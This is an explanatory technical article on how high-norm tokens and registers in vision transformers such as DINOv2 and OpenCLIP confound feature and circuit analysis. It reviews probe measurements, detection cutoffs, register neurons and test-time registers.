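# High-norm tokens and registers as confounders in vision transformer circuit analysis

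## How vision transformers are taken apart into features and circuits

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by applying the standard language transformer to image patches with as few changes as possible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, part by part, what such a network computes, mostly in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the network's internal vectors that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that account for one behaviour.

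Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that, in large vision transformers, the tokens for a few patches of empty background often end up with very long internal vectors that hold information about the whole image. As a remedy, they proposed registers, which are extra input tokens tied to no patch. Both kinds of token could mislead someone who studies the model's features and circuits.

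### From pixels to an output

A vision transformer with 14-pixel patches divides a 224 × 224 colour photograph into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch contains 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (1,024 coordinates in the size that Dosovitskiy and colleagues named ViT-Large), then adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to that place in the grid. The result is a patch token, the vector that represents one square of the image as it passes through the network. The [CLS] token (short for "class") brings the sequence to 257 tokens. It starts from a learned value, belongs to no patch, and often serves at the end as the summary of the image.

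Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each part of the network adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who studied language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added, so content stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. They also suspect that part of a word's stream is often reserved for information about other words. A vision transformer's architecture would allow the same for image patches.

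Each layer of the network has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head for token *i* is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j*, and the matrix $W_V$ extracts the part of it that this head transmits. The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much of that part goes to token *i*, and $W_O$ converts the weighted sum into a form that the head can add to the stream. The head computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector from token *i* with a "key" vector from every token. For each *i* the weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing, and if one token's weight falls, the weight on other tokens must rise. Distance has no built-in role, so a patch of sky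 can receive content from a dog's ear at the far end of the picture in a single step.

The MLP, by contrast, acts on each token separately, using only the information already in that token's vector. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the vector's original size.

Layer normalisation comes before both blocks. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Two token vectors that point the same way therefore become nearly identical inputs to the next attention head, even if one is ten times as long as the other. The stream keeps the difference in length, though, and an update of ordinary size barely changes the direction of a very long vector. Much of the trouble with long tokens arises because researchers usually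 record the stream before this rescaling, while the network's blocks work on the vectors after it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the [CLS] token and passes it to a read-out. In a classifier, the read-out is a linear layer that produces a score, or logit, for each class. CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, compares the image's vector with the vector of a text such as "a photo of a dog". Programs that label every region of an image read the patch tokens directly. In a model that reads out only [CLS], a patch token can affect the answer only if attention heads carry its content to [CLS], either directly or through other tokens.

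### Sparse autoencoders and their features

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on activations recorded from the finished model. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to patch tokens, the two steps are

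$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoding step compares the token's vector $x$ with every entry in the dictionary, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The decoding step adds up the directions of the remaining entries, each weighted by its activation in $z$, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training penalises both the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total activation, and the second penalty pushes most of $z$ to zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps only the *k* largest activations and does not need the second penalty. A feature is one unit of this dictionary together with its direction. Dictionaries are large. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for this kind of research on vision models, offers SAEs that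 turn a token of 768 coordinates into activations for 49,152 features.

SAE features come without labels, so people have to work out what each one means, usually by looking at the images and patches where it is most active. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) ranks reference images by a feature's mean activation over their patches, then overlays the patch activations on each image like a segmentation mask. If the mask consistently covers dogs' ears, the feature is labeled "dog's ear".

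SAEs can be used to test such a label. Stevens and colleagues encode a token with the SAE, change one feature's activation, decode the result, and add back the part of the original vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They then run the rest of the model on the edited vector. If suppressing a supposed "blue plumage" feature changes the bird species the model predicts, that supports both the label and the claim that the model uses the feature.

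### Ablation and attribution

Suppressing a feature is a form of ablation, in which the analyst replaces a component's activation with another value and observes what happens to the output. The component may be a feature, a neuron, an attention head or an entire token. The meaning of the result depends a good deal on the replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that it typically gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. The alternatives are to use a mean or median over many images, or a value from one other image, which is called resample ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across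 the chosen inputs and preserve what those inputs share. For example, if every image in the set shows a dog, replacing an activation with the mean preserves the information that a dog is present.

Activation patching makes a more controlled comparison by using two inputs that differ in one respect. In text, an analyst can change a single word. For images, *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) removes the object and uses an inpainting model to fill the gap with plausible background. Copying a component's activation from the altered image into the run on the original tests whether the component is necessary for the output. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore the output, and the two results can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that can each produce the output alone, so removing either one changes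 little and both look unimportant.

Running every ablation soon becomes impractical, because a dictionary of 49,152 features at 257 token positions allows more than 12 million separate ablations for one layer and one image. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once. An attribution is a score for how much an input patch or an internal component contributed to an output. Attribution patching computes this score by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the component's activation by the change the ablation would make to that activation. If the dog logit rises by 0.3 for each unit of a feature's activation, and the ablation would take the feature from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is a drop of 1.2. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) score every component this way with only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model.

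The estimate would be exact if the output followed a straight line between the two values. Transformers are nonlinear throughout, and Zhang and Wang (2026) derive the size of the resulting error in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Its leading term depends on the curvature of the network downstream and on the square of the change. Doubling the change therefore doubles the estimate but quadruples that part of the error, which is a reason to be careful with components whose activations are extreme. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the output is flat at the starting point, so the slope there understates a large effect. The usual fix is to average the slope over several points along the path, which takes more computation.

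### Circuits and faithfulness

Once the components have scores, an analyst can try to use them to explain one behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge is the contribution that one node adds to the residual stream and a later node takes as input. A circuit is a subset of those edges, such as the ones the model needs to recognise zebras.

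Nodes can also be SAE features. Marks and colleagues' graphs of a language model have a separate node for each feature at each token position, plus nodes for the SAE's reconstruction error. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies feature circuits to vision. Hundreds of patch tokens would make such a graph unreadable, so the paper averages each feature's activation over all tokens. This average loses the information about which tokens the activation came from. A feature with activation 1 on all 256 patches gets the same value as a feature with activation 256 on one patch and 0 on the rest.

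A circuit is faithful if the model keeps most of its behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful when performance on the task falls by no more than a small, fixed amount. Marks and colleagues instead compute the fraction of the score lost by ablating every node that the circuit recovers on its own. If the dog score is 10 in the full model, 2 with every node ablated, and 8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points lost when every node is ablated, a faithfulness of 75 per cent. Faithfulness is always relative to the kind of ablation used. It also does not test whether the nodes are labelled correctly, so a circuit can reproduce the model's output almost perfectly while the analyst is wrong about what half of its nodes represent.

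### Three assumptions and a patch of sky

People who use these tools usually rely on three assumptions, often without stating them:

- The position assumption: a token describes the patch beneath it.
- The magnitude assumption: a large activation means importance.
- The removal assumption: a component whose removal hurts an output carries evidence for that output.

Each of them has some basis. A patch token starts out encoding only its patch and position, and the residual stream keeps that content unless something cancels it. Large activations often have large effects. But in a photograph of a dog on grass under a plain blue sky, one patch of the sky might become a high-norm token, meaning a patch token whose vector is far longer than most others in the same layer. Attention might also have filled that token with information about the dog.

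The position assumption then fails. A "dog" feature can be active on the sky token, so the mask over the image will show a bright square on empty sky. An analyst might discard the feature as noise or label it "sky". Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, object more generally that self-attention mixes information from the entire image, so the patch where a feature is active need not be the patch that caused the activity.

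Differences in vector length undermine the magnitude assumption. Suppose the sky token has length 500 and a token on the dog's face has length 50, and a feature's direction accounts for a tenth of the first vector and six tenths of the second. Ignoring biases, the encoding step gives activations of 50 and 30, so the sky token ranks above the face token. But layer normalisation removes most of the difference in length before the next attention head uses either token, so the proportions the head receives are closer to one tenth and six tenths. The feature is therefore more available to the model from the face token, the reverse of the ranking by activation. Stevens and colleagues rescale every vector to unit length before they train their SAE, which removes this effect of length but not the dog information in the sky token.

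Suppose an analyst sets the sky token to zero and the dog score falls. The token may have carried evidence for "dog", as the removal assumption implies, if a later head would have passed its content to [CLS]. But the score could also fall because heads that had attended strongly to this token now spread that attention over other tokens and add different content to the stream, or because the later layers never received a vector of zeros in training. Even if the token did carry evidence, that evidence came from the dog. An analyst who interprets the token by its position in the image could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on outdoor backgrounds to recognise dogs, and might then try to correct a bias the model does not have.

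Replacing the token with a mean is not clearly safer. If high-norm tokens fall on different patches in different images, the mean at any one position comes mostly from ordinary tokens. The replacement then removes both the high norm and the content, so the analyst cannot tell which mattered. Inpainting the dog leaves the sky's pixels unchanged but still changes the sky token, and a circuit search will detect that change.

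The way the parts work makes these errors possible, but only measurements on trained models can show how often they occur or how large they are.

In statistics, a confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so creates a misleading association between them. Here the word means, more loosely, a property of high-norm tokens or registers that changes a feature, a score or an edge for a reason other than the one the analyst infers. For example, the length of the sky token's vector is a confounder when it raises a feature's activation and the analyst concludes that the concept is more strongly present. The token's appearance in a circuit is not necessarily a confounder. If the model really does route information about the dog through the sky token, a circuit without that token would be wrong. Registers have no underlying image patch, so the position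 assumption cannot mislead analysts about them. The other two assumptions still can, because a register may have a very long vector, and a model trained with registers may perform worse without them for reasons unrelated to dogs.

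## What measurements on trained models show

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens while investigating why DINOv2 did poorly with LOST, an algorithm that locates objects from a model's patch tokens. LOST works well with models trained by DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, which trains vision transformers on images without labels, and DINOv2 is strong at other tasks such as depth estimation. Maps of DINOv2's patch tokens showed a few bright spots, mostly on plain background, that DINO's maps did not have.

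The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms. (A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.) In ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, with 40 layers, most patch tokens have a norm between 0 and 100 after the last layer, but a small group has norms roughly ten times the usual size. The distribution is bimodal, with two separate humps, so Darcet and colleagues could choose a cutoff between them by eye. They chose 150, and 2.37 per cent of tokens exceeded it, which would be about six tokens in an image of 256 patches.

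The high-norm tokens become distinct from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40. They appear only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues also compared six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, and only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

To find out which patches turn into high-norm tokens, Darcet and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each patch and its four neighbours just after the model had converted the pixels into vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The patches that later became high-norm tokens resembled their neighbours more closely than other patches did. The later growth in norm cannot have produced this resemblance, because the comparison uses vectors from before the first layer. The researchers conclude that the model learns to recognise patches that add little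 information and to reuse their tokens for something else.

A patch's position in the grid also affects how often its token has a high norm. At some positions, more than 20 per cent of tokens had high norms, and in the official DINOv2 model these positions formed vertical stripes. The stripes arose because the training code shrank the map of position embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without the usual smoothing step. Models trained with the smoothing had no stripes, but high-norm tokens were still more common near the border than in the centre, probably because people tend to photograph objects in the middle of the frame. Anyone who works with the official weights should expect both grid column and image content to affect where these tokens appear.

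### What linear probes find in the tokens

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict some property from vectors recorded in a trained network, without changing the network. If the probe does well on new images, the vectors must contain information about the property that one matrix multiplication can extract.

Darcet and colleagues used two probes to look for local information in tokens. The first predicted each token's grid position. It was correct for 41.7 per cent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 per cent of high-norm tokens, and its average distance from the true position rose from 0.79 to 5.09. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. This gap may well understate how much information about their own patches high-norm tokens have lost, because they sit mostly on plain patches, which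 ought to be easier to reconstruct than textured ones.

A low probe score, however, is weaker evidence than a high one. Darcet and colleagues appear to have trained a single probe for each task and compared its scores on the two groups. More than 97 per cent of tokens are ordinary, so such a probe learns mostly from them. It could fail on a vector ten times as long even if that vector still encoded the position in another form. The scores do show that high-norm tokens hold less local information in the form found in other tokens.

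To test for global information, the researchers took one random patch token from each image, either ordinary or high-norm, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. On Aircraft, a dataset of photographs of different types of aeroplane, accuracy was 17.1 per cent with an ordinary token, 79.1 per cent with a high-norm token and 87.3 per cent with the [CLS] token. On a dataset of cars, accuracy was 10.8 per cent with an ordinary token and 85.2 per cent with a high-norm one. A patch of empty sky cannot show which type of aeroplane is in the picture, so attention must have brought that information to the token from elsewhere.

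On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 everyday classes, the gap was much smaller, with 65.8 per cent for ordinary tokens and 69.0 per cent for high-norm ones. The size of the gap seems to depend on the set-up. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the Large DINOv2 model, using a token from the centre of the image to represent the ordinary ones. They got 73.3 per cent from the central token and 84.5 per cent from a high-norm token, close to the 85.6 per cent from [CLS].

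A classifier given one ordinary patch token, picked at random, chooses the right class out of 1,000 in 65.8 per cent of cases, so ordinary tokens must also hold a good deal of information about the rest of the image. The assumption that a token describes the patch beneath it is therefore only roughly true of any token in this model, and it is least accurate for high-norm tokens.

These scores don't show whether the model uses the information, since attention heads may never carry it to [CLS]. Darcet and colleagues hypothesize that large models use these tokens to store, process and retrieve global information, but the probes provide evidence only about storage. Some of their observations suggest that retrieval may be selective. In OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, the high-norm tokens stood out in the keys and queries of an attention layer but not in the values. Heads transmit the values,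 so a head that attends to these tokens may pass on little of what makes them unusual.

The norm itself also carries little information about the image. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which includes a study of vision models, finds that in the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, fewer than four activations per image are far larger than all the others. These massive activations occur in fixed coordinates of seemingly random patch tokens, and their values hardly change between images. Such nearly constant values cannot distinguish one type of aeroplane from another, so the class information that a probe finds must be mostly in the other coordinates. A token can therefore have a high norm for one reason and be informative for another, and ranking tokens by norm does not show which are most informative.

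### The 2026 reassessment

Most of this evidence came from one family of models, and much of it from ViT-g alone. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the measurements on public versions of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, which is trained on labelled images. They also tested Swin and PVT, two hierarchical models with no [CLS] token. To measure norms and compare tokens with their neighbours, they ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through each model and recorded the last layer's output. They labelled the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. The paper credits this rule to Darcet and colleagues, but they used the cutoff of 150.

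The reassessment by Baxevanakis and colleagues only partly supports the original finding on model size. The largest versions of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP all had high-norm tokens, but so did OpenCLIP's Base model and DeiT-III's Small. OpenCLIP's Base model had considerably larger norms than its Huge model. Baxevanakis and colleagues present this as a correction to the claim that models above 300 million parameters develop the problem. The correction is milder than it sounds, because Darcet and colleagues had already seen outliers in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at Base size and had suggested that the training method plays a part.

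The link between outlier tokens and redundant patches held in ViT-g, where outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as other tokens to lie in regions with little information. It also held in the DeiT-III Medium and OpenCLIP Base models. It was reversed in DINOv2's Small model, which has no visible artifacts. Swin showed only a slight tendency in the expected direction, and PVT showed none.

Each cell of the table gives the probe result for ordinary tokens on the left and for the top 2 per cent by norm on the right. The models divide images into different numbers of patches, so the position scores are comparable only within a row.

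| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

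For ViT-g, the replication is clear on all three measures, with an ImageNet gap of 18 points compared with the original 3. Outliers also do better at classification and worse at pixel reconstruction in OpenCLIP Base and DeiT-III Medium. The loss of positional information is well supported for ViT-g but doubtful for the other two models. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that outliers do worse on position in those models too, but in OpenCLIP Base the outliers do worse only by average distance and have higher accuracy, the paper's preferred measure. In DeiT-III Medium, the two groups are half a point apart in accuracy, and the outliers are slightly closer to the right place on average.

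DINOv2 Small is a control because its top 2 per cent are just the longest of its ordinary tokens. The position probe still does 9 points worse on them, and the pixel error is about a third higher. Longer vectors apparently carry less local information even in a model without high-norm tokens, so a gap on these two probes does not prove that a model has any. The classification gap better distinguishes models with high-norm tokens from those without, since it is 1.4 points in DINOv2 Small and between 10 and 18 in ViT-g, OpenCLIP Base and DeiT-III Medium.

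The hierarchical models do not fit the original account. In Swin, the outliers reconstruct pixels slightly better than other tokens, while in PVT they are worse for classification but predict position perfectly. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve positional information. They also found that accuracy rose steadily with norm. The perfect score may have a simpler explanation. PVT's final grid has only 7 × 7 cells, so the top 2 per cent amounts to about one token per image. If that token nearly always fell in the same cell, a probe could score 100 per cent without learning much about position.

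The reassessment also separates high attention from high norm, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same thing. In DINOv2's Large model, some images produced a bright spot in the [CLS] token's attention but no matching spot in the norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues call such a token a high-attention token and do not count it as high-norm. The layer they measured may explain part of the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues followed the largest patch norm through the same model and found that it dropped in the last layer, which made the outliers hard to tell from other tokens there, so they used the second-to-last layer instead. Some of the high-attention tokens may therefore have been high-norm one layer earlier.

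### How to decide which tokens count

The simplest detection rule is a fixed cutoff, such as the 150 that Darcet and colleagues chose. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders in CLIP, also uses one. A fixed cutoff works well if the distribution of norms has two peaks and the cutoff falls between them, but the same number does not work across models. Jiang and colleagues kept 150 for DINOv2's Large model and used 75 for OpenCLIP. On ViT-g, where ordinary norms run up to 100, a cutoff of 75 could label ordinary tokens as outliers. On DeiT-III's Small model, most tokens have norms between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would label nearly all of them as outliers.

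Ranking avoids the problem of scale. *SinkPruner* (2026), which describes a way to discard redundant image tokens in multimodal language models, argues for ranking the tokens within each encoder because nobody then has to work out a new cutoff for every model. (It also reports that 2.37 per cent of DINOv2's tokens exceed 150. The figure is identical to Darcet and colleagues', so it should not count as independent confirmation.)

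A percentile cut is a weak test because it fixes the proportion of outliers in advance. Darcet and colleagues looked for a separate group of high-norm tokens and found that it made up 2.37 per cent of tokens in one model. A top-2-per-cent rule labels 2 per cent of tokens as outliers in every model, even those with no separate group. DINOv2's Base model has a narrow, symmetrical distribution of norms, but the rule would still label thousands of its tokens as outliers across a few thousand images.

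Mixed groups also distort the measurements that researchers go on to make. Suppose that a share $p$ of the labelled tokens really are high-norm tokens and the rest are ordinary. The accuracy of a given probe on the labelled group is then

$$a_{\text{labelled}} = p\, a_{\text{high}} + (1-p)\, a_{\text{ordinary}}$$

SigLIP 2, another family of image–text models, provides a realistic value for $p$. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a cutoff of 100 on the Base version and excluded 0.1 per cent of tokens. If those were all the high-norm tokens, only one in twenty of the tokens labelled by a top-2-per-cent rule would be high-norm, so $p$ would be 0.05. With the Aircraft accuracies from ViT-g, the labelled group would score 0.05 × 79.1 + 0.95 × 17.1, or about 20 per cent, and a true gap of 62 points would appear as a gap of about 3. The opposite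 error is smaller. In ViT-g, a top-2-per-cent rule would miss about one in six of the tokens with norms above 150.

Applying the percentage to a different layer also risks selecting ordinary tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoder features, takes the top 2.37 per cent of DINOv2 tokens by norm at layer 8. But high-norm tokens form a separate group only around layer 15 in ViT-g and at layer 17 in the Large model, and the smaller models have no such group. Many of the tokens selected in the study may therefore be ordinary.

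A third criterion uses attention, so it does not depend on the scale of the norms. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from all the others. They count a patch token as a sink if [CLS] attends to it at least as much as to itself, averaged over the heads of one chosen layer. In the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, they found only two or three naturally occurring tokens per image with extreme norms. They acknowledge that their rule misses some of these tokens. It also cannot work in Swin or PVT, which lack a [CLS] token, and it may pick up the high-attention tokens that Baxevanakis and colleagues distinguish from high-norm tokens.

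The safest approach is to plot the norms for the model and layer being studied and place the cutoff in the gap between the humps, if there is one. If the norms form a single narrow hump, there is no high-norm group to separate. DeiT-III's Small model is harder because its norms form one skewed hump with a tail from about 900 to 1,400. Any cutoff for this model is somewhat arbitrary, so a result found with one cutoff deserves little trust until it also holds with several others.

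### Which models and layers have high-norm tokens

The table below collects the reports by model family. An empty cell means that these sources give no clear answer.

| Family | Sizes with high-norm tokens | Sizes without | Where they appear | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | | Small, Base | | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | Large, Huge, giant | Tiny, Small, Base | layer 17 of 24 (Large); about layer 15 of 40 (giant) | Darcet and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |
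| MAE | | Large | | Darcet and colleagues; *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* |
| DeiT-III | Small, Medium, Base, Large, Huge | | | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| CLIP | Large | | layer 13 of 24 | *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* |
| OpenCLIP | Base, Large, Huge, giant | | layer 6 of 12 (Base) | Jiang and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 | Base, So400m | | last few layers (Base) | Wu and colleagues |
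| PVT | all tested except b0 | b0 | | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| Swin | in clusters | | | Baxevanakis and colleagues |

The entry for DeiT-III Small has some further support. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) also found high-norm tokens in that model, although it shares an author with the 2026 reassessment. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces DINOv2's successor, also reports outliers during training, some in whole patch tokens and others in single coordinates.

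The layer being studied matters as much as size. Jiang and colleagues tracked the largest patch norm through each block, averaged over 1,000 images. In both OpenCLIP Base and DINOv2 Large, it jumped after the MLP of a single layer, and high attention from [CLS] appeared soon after. They trace the jump to a small number of MLP neurons, which they call register neurons. High-norm tokens are therefore unlikely to confound an analysis that covers only the layers before the jump. The last layer is a less reliable place to check for them. In SigLIP 2's Base model, Wu and colleagues saw the strongest outliers in the second-to-last layer and a steadier output after it, much like the drop in DINOv2 Large. They also found high-norm tokens in diffusion transformers, which generate images, but most prominently in the middle layers.

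No single factor explains which models in the table have high-norm tokens. MAE trains a model to fill in hidden patches, and Darcet and colleagues suggest that it avoids high-norm tokens because its objective is purely local and doesn't require a summary of the image. But DINO trains a summary and has no high-norm tokens. They treat DINO as an exception among modern models, but they compare a Base-sized DINO with the giant DINOv2. DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens at Base size either, so size may be the reason in both cases. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III do develop them at Base size, so the size threshold must depend on how the model learns. Darcet and colleagues say they could not fully determine which aspects of training are responsible.

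## What happens when high-norm tokens are moved or removed

A probe can show that a high-norm token contains information, but not whether the model depends on that information or on the token at all. Researchers can test this by editing a trained model's activations while it processes an image. The weights stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the edit. Jiang and colleagues did the most detailed work of this kind, mainly on OpenCLIP's Base model with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16), and repeated the central steps on DINOv2's Large model.

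### The neurons behind the high norms

In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, high-norm tokens appear directly after the MLP of layer 6. An MLP adds each neuron's fixed output direction to a token's vector, scaled by the neuron's activation. A few very active neurons can therefore make the vector long if their output directions are similar.

Jiang and colleagues averaged the activation of every layer-6 neuron over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, once at the patch with the highest norm and once at a random ordinary patch. At the high-norm patch, most averages were close to zero, and fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations. In layer 17 of DINOv2-Large, fewer than 25 neurons stood out in the same way. The activation maps of individual neurons in this group match the norm map almost perfectly, so the neurons respond at all of an image's high-norm tokens, not just the one with the highest norm.

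Neurons like these are the register neurons, and the algorithm that finds them has three steps:

1. For each image *i* in a set of *M* images, list the positions $O_i$ where the token's norm exceeds a cutoff.
2. For every neuron *n* in every layer $\ell$ up to a chosen maximum, average the activation over those positions, then over the images.
3. Return the *k* neurons with the highest averages.

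The average in the second step is

$$\bar a_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$$

where $a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$ is the neuron's activation at position *p* of image *i*. In OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues searched up to layer 5 and kept ten neurons. In DINOv2 they searched up to layer 17 and kept 45.

The OpenCLIP search stops one layer before the high-norm tokens appear, so it returns neurons upstream of the layer-6 neurons described above. Editing these upstream neurons changes the layer-6 activations without any further intervention, so earlier layers determine where the high-norm tokens will form before any norm is unusual. An analyst who looks for the cause only in the layer where the norms jump will find only its last step.

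The ranking is crude. It uses only the activations at high-norm positions, so a neuron that is very active on every patch would also score well. It ignores how strongly each neuron writes to the residual stream. The case that it identifies the right neurons depends on the results of editing them.

### Moving a high-norm token

The edit takes each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copies it to a chosen target position *t*, and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else:

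$$a'_n(p) = \begin{cases} \max_q a_n(q) & \text{if } p = t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 40 on one patch of sky, 35 on another and almost zero elsewhere. If the target is a patch on a dog's face, the intervention sets the neuron's activation to 40 there and to zero on both patches of sky. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

When Jiang and colleagues moved the register neurons' activations to a random patch, that patch ended up with a high norm and received strong attention from [CLS], while all other patches had low values for both. With several targets, they could arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. The same edit on an equal number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' large activations. A large activation is therefore not enough, and the neuron's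 output direction must matter too. The register neurons they examined in layer 5 of OpenCLIP have especially large output weights in a few coordinates, such as 408 and 579, which fits the earlier finding that massive activations occur in fixed coordinates.

Because the experiment edits the whole group of neurons together, it doesn't show which of them are necessary. Jiang and colleagues also note that attention layers or position embeddings may contribute to the high norms. Still, unlike the measurements, the edit creates a high-norm token on a patch that would not otherwise have had one.

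Labeling register neurons by the patches that activate them most is misleading. Those patches are mostly plain background, so "clear sky" or "blank wall" would look like a good label. Such a label would fairly describe the input that triggers the neuron, but not what the neuron does in the network. Jiang and colleagues describe the neurons' role as independent of the image. That is true of their effect, which is the same on a dog's face as on the sky, but the image helps determine where the neurons are active in an unedited run.

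### Test-time registers

The register neurons' activations can also be moved to a token that isn't a patch. Jiang and colleagues add an extra token to the sequence, initialized as a vector of zeros, and send the activations there. In the first layers, this token exchanges information with the others through attention, as any token does. The register neurons then give it a high norm, and later heads attend to it as they would have attended to a patch of sky. The patch tokens keep ordinary norms. The added token is called a test-time register and requires no training.

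Initializing the added token with random noise that matches the statistics of the patch tokens, or with the mean patch token, gave nearly the same results as initializing it with zeros. One register seems to be enough. When Jiang and colleagues divided the register neurons among five added tokens in DINOv2, the registers' combined contribution to the other tokens in the last attention layer had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with that of a single register.

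The test-time register also takes over the content of the high-norm patch tokens it replaces. In the ImageNet probe on DINOv2's Large model, it scored 84.5 per cent, the same as a high-norm patch token and well above the central patch's 73.3 per cent. A trained register, from the version of the model that Meta trained with registers, scored 83.1 per cent. The comparison lacks a control token that starts blank and never receives the register neurons' activations. Such a token might collect much of the same information just by taking part in attention, as [CLS] does, so the probe does not prove that a high norm causes a token to gather global information.

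The table compares the edited models with the originals and, for DINOv2, with the separately trained version that has four registers. The first three rows report results from linear probes on the models' outputs. The last three give the percentage of images in which LOST, the object-discovery algorithm that led to the discovery of high-norm tokens, correctly locates an object.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv2, test-time register | DINOv2, trained registers | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, test-time register |
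|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| ADE20K segmentation (mean overlap, %) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| NYUv2 depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.603 | 0.595 |
| VOC 2007 object discovery (%) | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| VOC 2012 object discovery (%) | 36.8 | 57.9 | 60.2 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| COCO 20k object discovery (%) | 25.4 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 23.4 | 23.6 |

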